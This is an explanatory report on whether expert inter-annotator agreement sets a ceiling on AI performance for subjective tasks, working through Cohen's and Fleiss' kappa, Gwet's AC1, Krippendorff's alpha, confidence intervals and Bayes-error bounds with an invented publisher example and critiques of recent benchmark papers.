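# Expert agreement as a ceiling for judging AI on subjective tasks

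## What does it mean to use expert agreement as a ceiling?

Inter-annotator agreement measures how often independent raters give the same label to the same items. Researchers collect it mainly to check the quality of human judgments. When a task has no answer key and the experts disagree, many researchers also use the experts' level of agreement as a ceiling, the highest score that anyone could expect of an AI system on that task. They then treat a system that scores close to the ceiling as about as good as the experts.

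Suppose a publisher wants to know whether an AI system can spot bad research summaries. It gives three senior experts the same 2,000 summaries and asks them to say, yes or no, whether each one has a serious flaw. Each expert says yes to half of them. Each pair of experts agrees on 1,490 summaries, and all three agree on 1,235.

The publisher uses these answers to calculate how far the experts agree. The simplest measure is the share of summaries on which a pair of experts gave the same answer, here 74.5 percent. (More refined measures correct for chance agreement.) The publisher also merges the three sets of answers by majority vote to give each summary one consensus label. It then runs the AI system on the same summaries, scores it against the consensus labels, and compares that score with the 74.5 percent. If the two are close, the publisher announces that its system performs at the level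 of senior experts.

Expert agreement only makes sense as a ceiling if the experts work independently. Resnik and Lin (2010) point out in *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, a handbook chapter on testing language software, that someone who reviews a colleague's labels tends to accept them in unclear cases. This raises the agreement figure without improving anyone's judgment.

Real evaluations follow the same steps, with variations. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated grader, a program that checks whether an AI system's answer to a clinical question meets criteria that physicians wrote. Three other physicians made the same 1,296 checks. The grader scored 0.930 out of 1 against their majority vote. The physicians averaged 0.904 when the team scored each of them against the other two, with a fourth physician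 settling the cases where those two disagreed. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, had professionals compare pieces of work from their own occupations. An automated grader agreed with the professionals 66 percent of the time, while the professionals agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. The OpenAI team published the grader but still recommends human experts.

Other papers draw stronger conclusions. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that three experts agreed with one another on 92.6 percent of annotations and with an AI pipeline on 95.7 percent, and concludes that the pipeline "operates within the range of human expert judgment." *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls its experts' 71.4 percent agreement a "practical upper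 bound."

### Why experts disagree

In this report, a task is subjective when competent people given the same item and instructions can still reach different answers. The professionals in GDPval judged correctness, but they also weighed structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance, which can't be looked up. Subjectivity comes in degrees, even within one set of answers. The physicians in the study by Zhao and colleagues averaged 0.962 when judging whether an answer had done a clinical calculation properly, but 0.801 when judging whether it had applied the medical evidence properly.

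Experts sometimes disagree because one of them makes a careless mistake. For example, an expert skimming a summary might miss that it gives the sample size as 4,000 when the study had 400 patients. She would change her answer as soon as someone pointed out the error. In lecture slides for a language-processing course at the University of Edinburgh, Shay Cohen gives the example of a rater who forgets a detail of the guidelines.

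Differing standards are another matter. Two experts both notice that a summary leaves out the study's main limitation. One calls that serious and the other calls it minor, and each would give the same answer again next week. Usually the instructions have left the case open, and better instructions can help a lot. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, sorted political texts by hand under the rules they had drawn up from 14 published studies. On one task their agreement was only about 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They rewrote the rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, labeled the same texts again, and reached 0.64. (The three coders were also the authors of the new rules, so some of the gain may come from having thought the hard cases through.)

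Some items have no single right answer. A summary might be fair to a specialist but misleading to a layperson, and the term "serious flaw" doesn't specify which reader counts. Nakamura and colleagues argue that some texts will support several defensible readings no matter how carefully anyone writes the rules. A stricter rule could force agreement on such texts, but it might no longer measure what the researchers cared about.

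The best attempt to measure how much each source contributes to disagreement uses HealthBench, a large collection of health conversations in which physicians judged AI systems' replies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of those judgments by 186 physicians. Which physician was judging accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in the labels, so differences in strictness between physicians explain little of it. The criterion accounted for 15.8 percent. The remaining 81.8 percent was specific to the case, but the analysis can't tell how much of that came from physicians seeing a case differently and how much from momentary lapses in judgment. Separating the two would require asking the same physician to judge the same case twice.

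Surprisingly, Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. This suggests some of the disagreement is fixable, though these problems explained only about 3 percent of the variation. They still hold that physician disagreement "sets a structural ceiling on performance."

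What a ceiling could mean depends on why experts disagree. Some disagreements come from slips, which a system that never gets tired might avoid. Others come from differing standards, in which case clearer instructions change the level of agreement and therefore the supposed ceiling. When an item has no right answer, the system earns a point for siding with the majority.

### Scoring a system against the consensus

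The gold standard is the set of labels that evaluators treat as correct. It is less authoritative than its name suggests. In the publisher's case, it is the majority vote of three people, who split two to one on 765 of their 2,000 verdicts.

Say the majority vote marks 1,001 summaries as seriously flawed and the other 999 as sound. The AI system also flags 1,001 summaries, though not the same ones:

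| | Consensus: serious flaw | Consensus: no serious flaw |
|---|---|---|
| System: serious flaw | 746 | 255 |
| System: no serious flaw | 255 | 744 |

Precision is the share of the system's flags that the gold standard bears out: 746 of 1,001, or 0.745. Recall is the share of the flawed summaries that the system caught, and since it flagged exactly as many as the experts did, recall is also 746 of 1,001. The F1 score combines the two into a single number by taking their harmonic mean:

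F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When precision and recall are equal, as here, F1 equals both of them. When they differ, F1 sits closer to the lower one, and this is the reason for using it. A system that flagged all 2,000 summaries would have perfect recall and a precision of about 0.50. The ordinary average of those is 0.75, which would look like expert-level work from a system that exercises no judgment at all. Its F1 is 0.67. (F1 also takes no account of the bottom right cell, the 744 sound summaries that the system correctly left alone.)

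The publisher's system has an F1 of 0.745. It matches the consensus on 1,490 summaries (746 plus 744), the same number on which any two experts agree with each other. Anyone who treats expert agreement as the ceiling would conclude that the system has no room to improve.

The numbers are invented but plausible. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians gave the same verdict on 74.4 percent of 977 items. The team also computed an F1 score between the physicians, treating each in turn as the gold standard for the other. The score was 0.756 on the 911 items whose wording was identical for both physicians, and the team used it as the reference line for automated graders.

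### Where the idea comes from

*Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs* (Gale, Church and Yarowsky, 1992) contains an early statement of the idea. The three worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories on programs that decide which meaning of a word a writer intended, such as whether a "crane" is a bird or a machine. One program averaged 92 percent accuracy over twelve test words, and they wanted to know how good that was.

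Their floor was a simple program that always picks a word's most common meaning. It was right 75 percent of the time, on average, for words with more than one meaning. For the ceiling, they assumed that "our ability to measure performance is largely limited" by how reliable human judgments are. If the judges are unreliable, you can't tell a very good program from a fairly good one.

The estimate depended heavily on what the judges had to do. In an earlier experiment by Julia Jorgensen, nine people sorted sentences into piles by the meaning of a word. They agreed only 68 percent of the time, which put the ceiling below the floor and made it unusable. Gale and colleagues then chose an easier task, in which five judges saw pairs of text snippets and decided whether a word had the same meaning in both. This gave a figure of 96.8 percent. The two figures are not quite comparable, since Jorgensen's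 measures agreement between people and the second measures how often each judge sided with the majority of the five, but most people would accept that the new task was far easier.

They also considered programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. Human judges agreed about 95 percent of the time on that task, and most programs were already near that limit. They suggested refining the experiment so that it could again separate better programs from worse ones.

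By the time Resnik and Lin wrote their chapter, the idea had become conventional wisdom, but it had also changed. They begin with the older version, that human agreement "defines the upper limit on our ability to measure automated performance." Then they ask whether anyone could expect a program to match human labels 95 percent of the time if the humans match each other only 75 percent of the time. For this reason, they conclude, people generally view human agreement as the upper bound on "automatic performance." Within one paragraph, they move from a limit on measuring performance to a limit on performance itself. The first doesn't imply the second, just as a bathroom scale that is only accurate to the nearest five pounds limits how precisely you can know your weight without limiting the weight itself.

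Students learn the later version. In his slides for the Edinburgh course, Ivan Titov describes the agreement rate as an "upper bound (human ceiling)" on the accuracy of a system evaluated on that data.

The intuition does have some basis, though. If the publisher had hired only two experts and used the first one's answers as the gold standard, the second would match her on 74.5 percent of the summaries. A system that matched her on 95 percent would have to reproduce much of what is peculiar to her, including her mistakes and her own idea of what counts as serious. It is hard to see why anyone would want that or call it better judgment. A score far above the experts' agreement rate therefore seems to measure something other than correctness.

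### Two versions of the claim

Calling expert agreement a ceiling can mean either of two things. The strict claim is that no system can score higher than the level of agreement among experts, so a single sound counterexample would disprove it. The weak claim is that systems tend to score low on tasks where experts often disagree, which can be true despite exceptions.

There is decent evidence for the weak claim. For *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen searched the literature for exceptions to the strict claim. They found that agreement and system scores rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.51 across all the systems they collected. Nakamura and colleagues found much the same with recent language models. In the seven of their 14 tasks where the human coders agreed most, the humans' average agreement was 0.61, and twelve of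 the thirteen models had agreement with the humans of between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven tasks, average human agreement was 0.28, and the same twelve models' agreement with the humans was between 0.29 and 0.44.

Those last figures are hard to reconcile with the strict claim. On the harder tasks, all twelve models agreed with the humans slightly or considerably more than the humans agreed with each other. The coders were doctoral students with no prior training session, and the team concedes that a trained group would probably have agreed more. With only 100 texts per task, the difference between 0.28 and 0.29 is meaningless, but the difference between 0.28 and 0.44 is harder to dismiss.

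## How is agreement among experts measured?

The publisher's experts agree on 74.5 percent of the summaries, but some of that agreement could be due to chance. Each expert says yes half the time, so two experts who answered by tossing coins would still agree on about half of the summaries. Kappa statistics correct for this by measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

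With more than two experts, uncorrected agreement can be defined in more than one way. The 74.5 percent figure is an average over pairs of experts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, instead counts the items on which all annotators agree. By that definition, the publisher's experts agree on 1,235 of 2,000 summaries, or 61.75 percent, and a ceiling based on that figure would be almost 13 points lower.

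### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced his kappa in 1960, for two raters:

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, the share of items to which both raters gave the same label, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. To see where pₑ comes from, imagine shuffling each expert's answers among the summaries, so that she keeps the same number of yeses but they land anywhere. If one expert says yes to a share *a* of the items and the other to a share *b*, they will both say yes to an item with probability *a* × *b*, and both say no with probability (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*). So:

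pₑ = *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

Any two of the publisher's experts produce this table:

| | Second expert: yes | Second expert: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert: yes | 745 | 255 | 1,000 |
| First expert: no | 255 | 745 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Observed agreement is (745 + 745) / 2,000 = 0.745. Each expert says yes half the time, so chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Kappa is (0.745 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.49, which means the experts' agreement is 49 percent of the way from chance to perfect.

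Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree exactly as often as shuffled answers would. It can fall below 0 if they agree less often than that. Except when agreement is perfect, it is lower than raw agreement, so a ceiling of 0.49 and a ceiling of 74.5 percent can describe the same people. (The system's F1 of 0.745 is on yet another scale.)

### Fleiss' kappa

In 1971 the biostatistician Joseph Fleiss published a version for three or more raters. It uses the same formula for kappa but works out both ingredients differently. Let *n* be the number of raters, *N* the number of items, and yᵢ the number of raters who say yes to item *i*. Agreement on that item is the share of pairs of raters who match:

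Pᵢ = [yᵢ(yᵢ − 1) + (*n* − yᵢ)(*n* − yᵢ − 1)] / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

If all three experts say yes, Pᵢ is 6/6, or 1. If two say yes and one says no, Pᵢ is 2/6, or 1/3, because only one of the three pairs of experts agrees. Observed agreement, pₒ, is the average of Pᵢ over all *N* items. The publisher has 1,235 summaries that score 1 and 765 that score 1/3, so pₒ is (1,235 + 255) / 2,000 = 0.745.

For chance agreement, Fleiss put everyone's answers into one pool. If *q* is the share of yeses among all *n* × *N* answers, then:

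pₑ = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

The publisher's experts gave 6,000 answers and 3,000 of them were yes, so pₑ is 0.5 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.49.

The two kappas match here because all three experts say yes equally often and every pair agrees equally often. They differ when raters say yes at different rates. Suppose two experts still agree on 1,490 summaries, but in all 510 disagreements the first says yes and the second says no. The first then says yes to 1,255 summaries and the second to 745. Cohen's formula gives a chance agreement of 0.467 and a kappa of 0.52. Fleiss' formula uses their average yes-rate, which is still one half, and gives a kappa of 0.49.

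Oddly, Cohen's kappa goes up when two experts apply different standards. Artstein (2017), in the handbook chapter *Inter-annotator Agreement*, prefers Fleiss' approach because the reliability of a labeling procedure should not depend on who carries it out. In practice the choice often matters little. *Measures of Agreement with Multiple Raters* compares the two measures on four senior pathologists' ratings of 50 breast cancer biopsies and finds almost identical results, because the four pathologists used each category at similar rates.

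### What a pooled figure hides

If the publisher had hired a different panel, two of its experts might have agreed with each other on 1,800 summaries, while the third agreed with each of them on only 1,335. If each expert still said yes half the time, all three would still agree on 1,235 summaries and Fleiss' kappa would still be 0.49, but the pairwise kappas would be 0.80, 0.335 and 0.335. Fleiss' kappa alone would not show that the third expert judged the summaries differently from the other two.

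Artstein describes a real panel like this, in which five people judged the output of a language-generating program. Their agreement was 0.708 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure closely related to Fleiss' kappa. Every pair that included one person, annotator E, scored between 0.593 and 0.697, and every pair without E scored between 0.702 and 0.801. Artstein warns that E's differences deserve a closer look but don't make E a worse judge than the others. E might be the least experienced of the five or the only one who had read the instructions carefully.

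A low pairwise kappa can also come from a harder batch of items or from chance, rather than from one unreliable coder. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), three coders decided whether articles were about uncertainty over economic policy. Their pooled kappa was 0.74, and their pairwise kappas were 0.47, 0.83 and 0.90. The third coder agreed closely with both of the others, so no single coder stood out as unreliable. But each pair had coded a separate batch of 40 articles. The first two coders agreed with the third on 92.5 and 95 percent of articles, and with each other on only 75 percent. If all three had coded the same articles, the first two would have had to agree with each other on at least 87.5 percent. Their batch was probably harder, or they were unlucky.

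Pooling can also hide differences in agreement between kinds of items. Artstein reports a study in which four people rated the coherence of a computer character's replies from 1 to 5. Their overall alpha was a respectable 0.786. It was 0.794 on direct answers but only 0.097, barely better than chance, on the evasive replies the character gave when it had not understood a question. The raters could easily tell answers from evasions, which kept the overall figure high, but they could not reliably tell a good evasion from a bad one. A ceiling of 0.786 would therefore be far too high for the evasions, which made up about half of the data.

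### When almost everyone gives the same answer

Prevalence, the share of items that belong to the class of interest, has a large effect on kappa. Suppose the publisher receives a better batch of 2,000 summaries, and each expert flags only 300 of them. Any two experts still agree on 1,490, but the table looks different:

| | Second expert: yes | Second expert: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert: yes | 45 | 255 | 300 |
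| First expert: no | 255 | 1,445 | 1,700 |
| Total | 300 | 1,700 | 2,000 |

Raw agreement is 0.745, as before. Chance agreement is now 0.15² + 0.85², which is also 0.745, so kappa is exactly 0.

The two experts agree so often only because both usually find no serious flaw. Of the 300 summaries that the first expert flags, the second flags 45, or 15 percent, and she flags the same share of the rest. The publisher therefore can't use one expert's flags to predict the other's. Many researchers call the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox, but the low kappa correctly reflects this lack of association.

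*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* reports 92.6 percent agreement among its experts, but a kappa of only 0.067. The three experts reviewed labels that the AI pipeline had attached to the steps in AI agents' reasoning and to the links between those steps, and they marked nearly all of the labels correct. Both figures are correctly calculated as plain averages of six pairwise comparisons. On the 542 step labels that the first two experts both reviewed, they agreed 92.1 percent of the time, with a kappa of −0.014. The published percentages imply that one of them rejected about 39 labels, the other rejected about 4, and they had no rejections in common. Only the first and third experts agreed with each other noticeably more than chance would predict, with kappas of 0.197 and 0.233. There is therefore very little evidence that the experts could agree on which labels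 were wrong.

A second example is *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), in which three professionals for each of five languages judged whether 100 test questions called for culture-specific knowledge. The Danish questions came from citizenship and residence exams, so most answers were predictably yes (277 of 300). All three professionals agreed on 84 of the Danish questions, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.25.

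The arithmetic is right. Unanimous questions score 1 and the other 16 score 1/3, which gives an observed agreement of 0.893. Chance agreement is (277/300)² + (23/300)², or 0.858. Observed agreement exceeds chance by 0.035 out of a possible 0.142, which gives a kappa of 0.25. The majority labels also show that 82 of the 84 unanimous verdicts were yes. All three professionals said no to only two questions, so the study could hardly have shown whether they recognize a culturally neutral question. The Norwegian panel agreed less often than the Danish one (an average of 77 percent per pair, against 89) but had a higher kappa, 0.44, because its answers were more evenly divided between yes and no.

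### PABAK and Gwet's AC1

Some researchers respond by changing the chance correction. PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, fixes chance agreement at 0.5 for any task with two labels, however lopsided the answers. The formula then shrinks to:

PABAK = 2pₒ − 1

PABAK is raw agreement on a different scale, so it adds no information. The experts in the AI scientists study had a PABAK of 0.853, which is, within rounding, what you get by doubling their raw agreement of 92.6 percent and subtracting 1. The study mistakenly gives 92.6 percent as the PABAK in one place. PABAK assumes that experts who were guessing would say yes and no equally often, which is hard to believe of experts who know that serious flaws are rare.

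The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1, which keeps the form of kappa but calculates chance agreement as:

pₑ = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

Gwet assumes that raters know the answer to many items and guess only on the rest, and that two people guessing between two labels will match half the time. The formula estimates the amount of guessing from how close *q*, the share of yes answers, is to 0.5. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out, chance agreement can then never exceed 0.5. With Cohen's formula, it can come close to 1 when one answer dominates, which lowers kappa.

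The publisher's two batches show how differently these measures behave:

| | Each expert flags 50 percent | Each expert flags 15 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| Cohen's or Fleiss' kappa | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| PABAK | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

AC1 goes up in the second batch, even though the experts' flags there are unrelated to one another. Under the formula, lopsided answers count as evidence that the experts know what they are doing, but experts who say no out of habit also give lopsided answers. AC1 makes more sense when there is independent reason to think most items are easy.

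The measures often differ this much in practice. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators said yes to an item called "Complete" 11.8 percent of the time. On those answers, kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. The Danish panel had a kappa of 0.25 and an AC1 of 0.88. An evaluator can therefore get a high or low ceiling by choosing the coefficient. Publishing the full table of answers for each pair is safer, because anyone can then calculate all of these figures.

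### Ordered scales and missing answers

The measures so far treat every disagreement the same. This makes little sense if the publisher asks for a score from 1 to 5, since a 4 is much closer to a 5 than a 1 is. Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, gives larger disagreements larger penalties. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the total observed penalty to the total penalty expected if the answers were shuffled. With linear weights, the penalty is the distance between the scores, so a 1 against a 5 gets a penalty of 4. Quadratic weights square the distance, which makes the penalty 16.

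The choice of weights can more than double kappa for the same set of ratings. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) gives the diagnoses that two neurologists made of 149 patients in Winnipeg, on a four-step scale from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same step for only 64 patients but were one step apart for another 64. Calculated from these diagnoses, kappa is 0.21 without weights, 0.38 with linear weights, and 0.52 with quadratic weights.

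Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible still. It compares the disagreement observed with the disagreement expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average observed disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two labels, so alpha works for yes-or-no answers, ranks and measurements. It also works with any number of raters. For yes-or-no answers with no missing ratings, alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa, and for the publisher alpha is again 0.49.

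Alpha's main practical advantage is that the experts don't all have to judge every item. Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of ratings for each item, so researchers often discard items with missing ratings. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) simulated missing data by deleting ratings at random. When half the ratings were missing, Fleiss' kappa was off by more than 20 percent in all three scenarios, while alpha was off by less than 1 percent.

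### What counts as good agreement?

Many papers translate kappa into words. The most popular scale comes from Landis and Koch, who called values below 0 poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They offered no evidence for these cutoffs, which they called "clearly arbitrary" and proposed as benchmarks for discussing the neurologists' diagnoses in their paper.

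Other authors set different thresholds. The publisher's 0.49 is moderate according to Landis and Koch and "fair to good" on Fleiss's later scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the threshold for acceptable agreement at about 0.6. According to Artstein, computational linguists have mostly settled on 0.8, though they tolerate slightly lower values. Social scientists who follow Krippendorff's advice would discard anything below 0.667. According to *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, the level required depends on what the assessments are for. An agreement of 0.49 might be enough for choosing which summaries to recheck, but few people would accept it for deciding which patients need surgery.

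Fixed bands would be a problem even if everyone used the same ones, because kappa depends on the task as well as on the raters. If two raters are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their kappa is 0.36 when there are two equally common labels, which Landis and Koch would call fair. With ten equally common labels, and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, their kappa is 0.60, or moderate.

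The bands make even less sense for AC1, though *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* applies them to it. In that paper, one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 on the same patients, which raised their agreement from moderate to substantial. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* rejects this practice because values of AC1 and kappa are not comparable. In the publisher's second batch, the experts' flags are unrelated, yet their AC1 of 0.66 would count as substantial agreement.

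### How precise is a kappa?

The publisher had 2,000 summaries, but most evaluations collect several expert opinions on far fewer items. Suppose the three experts had judged only 100 summaries, with results in roughly the same proportions. A 95 percent confidence interval shows how much kappa could vary just because of which summaries were sampled.

Each summary's agreement score is either 1, with probability 0.6175, or 1/3, with probability 0.3825. The standard deviation of these scores is 2/3 × √(0.6175 × 0.3825), or 0.324. With 100 summaries, the standard error of observed agreement is 0.324 / √100, or 0.0324. Chance agreement varies little between samples when yes and no answers are about equally common, so the standard error of kappa is 0.0324 / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.065. The 95% confidence interval for kappa is 0.49 ± 1.96 × 0.065, or 0.36 to 0.62. With 200 summaries it is 0.40 to 0.58,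 and with all 2,000 it is 0.46 to 0.52.

If the publisher takes its ceiling from 100 summaries, a system with a kappa of 0.40 could be at the ceiling, and so could one with a kappa of 0.60. Real studies of this size are no more precise. With three raters and 100 questions per language, Thellmann and colleagues report an interval of 0.28 to 0.57 for Norwegian and −0.05 to 0.51 for Danish. The Danish interval is wide because the estimate depends on a few "no" answers. In the Polish study, 40 articles gave a kappa of 0.47, with an interval of 0.16 to 0.73.

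The shortcut above works because the publisher's labels are evenly split. In general, Zapf and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which draws items from the sample at random, with replacement, to make a new sample of the same size, and then recalculates kappa. This is repeated a thousand times or more, and the middle 95 percent of the results form the confidence interval. Many software packages instead use a formula that Fleiss meant only for testing whether the true kappa is zero. In simulations with 50 to 200 items, Zapf and colleagues found that intervals from this formula missed the true value too often. Gwet, in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, also calls it invalid for confidence intervals. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, considers it essential to report an interval, but an interval from the wrong formula can give false confidence.

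Even a correct interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of items. Artstein points out that researchers can't bootstrap the raters in the same way, because they would end up measuring how well a person agrees with herself. The publisher's interval of 0.46 to 0.52 therefore applies only to these three experts. Three others with equally good credentials might agree with each other much more or much less.

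## How high could a perfect system score?

The publisher could know exactly how often experts agree and still not know how well a system could do. A perfect system would always give the answer that most experts would give, and no system can match independent experts more often. It would still lose a point whenever the label it is scored against is the minority answer.

### The lowest possible ceiling

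Take a single summary, and let *q* be the share of all suitably qualified experts who would say that it has a serious flaw. (In the formulas for Fleiss' kappa and AC1, *q* described the whole batch. Here each summary has its own.) If the publisher picks two of these experts at random, they both say yes with probability *q*² and both say no with probability (1 − *q*)². So:

probability that two experts agree = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

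The perfect system gives the more common answer, so:

probability that the system matches one expert = max(*q*, 1 − *q*)

If 80 percent of experts would say yes, two experts agree 68 percent of the time (0.64 + 0.04), but a system that always says yes matches an expert 80 percent of the time. The system's rate is higher because it never gives the minority answer, while either of two experts might.

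The system's figure is always at least as high as the experts' figure. The experts' figure, *q* × *q* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *q*), is a weighted average of *q* and 1 − *q*, so it can't exceed the larger of them, which is the system's figure. The two figures are equal only when *q* is 0, 1 or exactly one half. The same argument works for tasks with more than two labels.

This also holds for the average over all items, so the experts' average agreement is the lowest the ceiling could be. A system could score above that average unless every item is either unanimous or evenly split.

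Agreement also limits how high the ceiling can go. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved the inequality behind this in 1967, in work on programs that copy the label of the most similar case they have seen. With unlimited data, the most similar case is practically identical to the new one, so copying its label is like asking a second expert about the same item. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gives two short proofs. If *D* is the rate at which two experts disagree and *E* is the perfect system's error rate, then:

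*D* ≤ 2*E*(1 − *E*)

The publisher's experts disagree on 25.5 percent of summaries, which means that *E* is at least 0.15. In terms of the agreement rate *A*, the two limits are:

*A* ≤ ceiling ≤ [1 + √(2*A* − 1)] / 2

For the publisher, a perfect system would match a single expert on somewhere between 74.5 and 85 percent of summaries.

### What the derivation assumes

If the experts don't work independently, they may agree more often than *q*² + (1 − *q*)², and their agreement rate could even exceed the true ceiling.

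The system also needs the same information as the experts. A system that reads only a patient's notes may be unable to predict what most doctors would say after examining the patient. Extra information can raise the score. For example, a system that knew which expert had labeled each summary and what her habits were could sometimes predict that she would disagree with the majority.

The experts whose agreement sets the ceiling must do the same task as the people who supplied the gold standard. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a case where the two groups worked from different versions of the same images. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of tiny photographs for testing image recognition. Its creators found the pictures by searching the internet for each category and then shrank them, so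 the labels in effect describe the full-size images. Another team later showed the shrunken pictures to new annotators, who were often unsure what the pictures showed, and collected about 50 labels for each. The lowest possible error rate calculated from these labels was higher than the error rate of an existing system.

### Slips or toss-ups?

The publisher's ceiling is between 74.5 and 85 percent, depending on why its experts disagree. Here are two explanations that fit the publisher's data perfectly.

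Explanation A is that experts make mistakes. Every summary has a right answer, and each expert independently gets it wrong 15 percent of the time. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. All three agree with probability 0.85³ + 0.15³ = 0.6175.

Explanation B is that many summaries are toss-ups. On 49 percent of summaries, every expert would give the same answer. On the other 51 percent, expert opinion is evenly split, so an expert chosen at random is equally likely to give either answer. Two experts would agree on all of the clear summaries and half of the toss-ups, for an agreement rate of 0.49 + 0.255 = 0.745. Three experts would all agree on the clear summaries and a quarter of the toss-ups, for a rate of 0.49 + 0.1275 = 0.6175.

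The table gives the share of summaries on which each pair of answers matches, with kappa in brackets. The held-out expert is a fourth expert whose answers did not count toward the majority.

| | A: experts slip | B: half are toss-ups |
|---|---|---|
| One expert and another | 74.5% (0.49) | 74.5% (0.49) |
| Perfect system and one expert | 85% (0.70) | 74.5% (0.49) |
| Perfect system and majority of three | 94% (0.88) | 74.5% (0.49) |
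| Held-out expert and majority of three | 81% (0.61) | 74.5% (0.49) |

If experts disagree because they sometimes make mistakes, a majority vote helps a lot. The majority of three experts is wrong only when at least two of them make a mistake on the same summary, which happens 6 percent of the time. With five experts, the majority would be right 97 percent of the time, and the ceiling would rise to match. If experts disagree because some cases are toss-ups, a bigger panel doesn't help, because the majority of five coin tosses is no easier to predict than a single toss.

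The publisher's system matches the majority vote of three experts on 74.5 percent of summaries. If experts disagree because half the summaries are toss-ups, no system could do better. If they disagree because they sometimes make mistakes, the system is almost 20 points below the highest possible score and clearly worse than an ordinary expert.

### Telling them apart

The publisher can't tell which explanation is right from the votes it already has. The probability that two experts agree on an item is 1 − 2*q*(1 − *q*), and the probability that three agree is 1 − 3*q*(1 − *q*). Both depend only on *q*(1 − *q*), so the rate at which pairs agree determines the rate of unanimous verdicts. With yes and no equally common overall, the expected mix of three-vote results is exactly the same under both explanations.

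Five votes per summary would be enough to tell them apart:

| Five experts' votes | A: experts slip | B: half are toss-ups |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 44% | 52% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 16% |
| 3–2 | 16% | 32% |

Slips usually leave one dissenter, while toss-ups often divide the panel almost evenly. If one of these two explanations were exactly right, the publisher could identify it more than 95 percent of the time by collecting two extra votes on each of 100 random summaries. Real batches usually contain some clear cases, some toss-ups and many summaries on which perhaps 70 or 90 percent of experts would agree, so estimating a ceiling between the two extremes takes more data.

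Another approach is to estimate the ceiling directly from the votes. The perfect system's average error against a single expert is the average of min(*q*, 1 − *q*), which statisticians call the Bayes error. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) estimate it by replacing *q* with the share of annotators who said yes. Their method needs only the votes, not the items, which is useful when the items are confidential, such as medical records.

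With only a few votes, however, the estimate is too optimistic. The publisher has 1,235 summaries with no dissent and 765 where a third of the votes dissent, so the estimated error is 0.1275 and the estimated ceiling is 87.25 percent, which is higher than the 85 percent maximum. Three votes can never split evenly, so every toss-up looks more settled than it is. Ushio and colleagues prove that the estimated ceiling is always too high on average. The overestimate shrinks quickly as votes are added for items on which most experts agree, and slowly for items near an even split. They calculate that with about 50 votes per picture, the estimate for a two-category version of CIFAR-10 is off by less than 0.3 percentage points on average.

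An evaluator with three votes per item can therefore estimate only a range for the ceiling. The agreement rate is at or below the ceiling, and the figure calculated from vote shares tends to be above it.

### Is 71.4 percent an upper bound?

The "practical upper bound" of 71.4 percent in the study by Lv and colleagues is the rate at which pairs of experts agreed. For each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, three experts from a pool of 16 chose the better report. The team then trained a model to write scoring criteria for each research question, and had a second model score reports against those criteria. On pairs held back for testing, the report that the experts preferred got the higher score 65.7 percent of the time.

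The agreement rate does not establish either of the team's conclusions: that its model has closed most of the gap to the human ceiling, and that the remaining errors are largely due to "genuinely ambiguous samples" rather than to the model's limitations.

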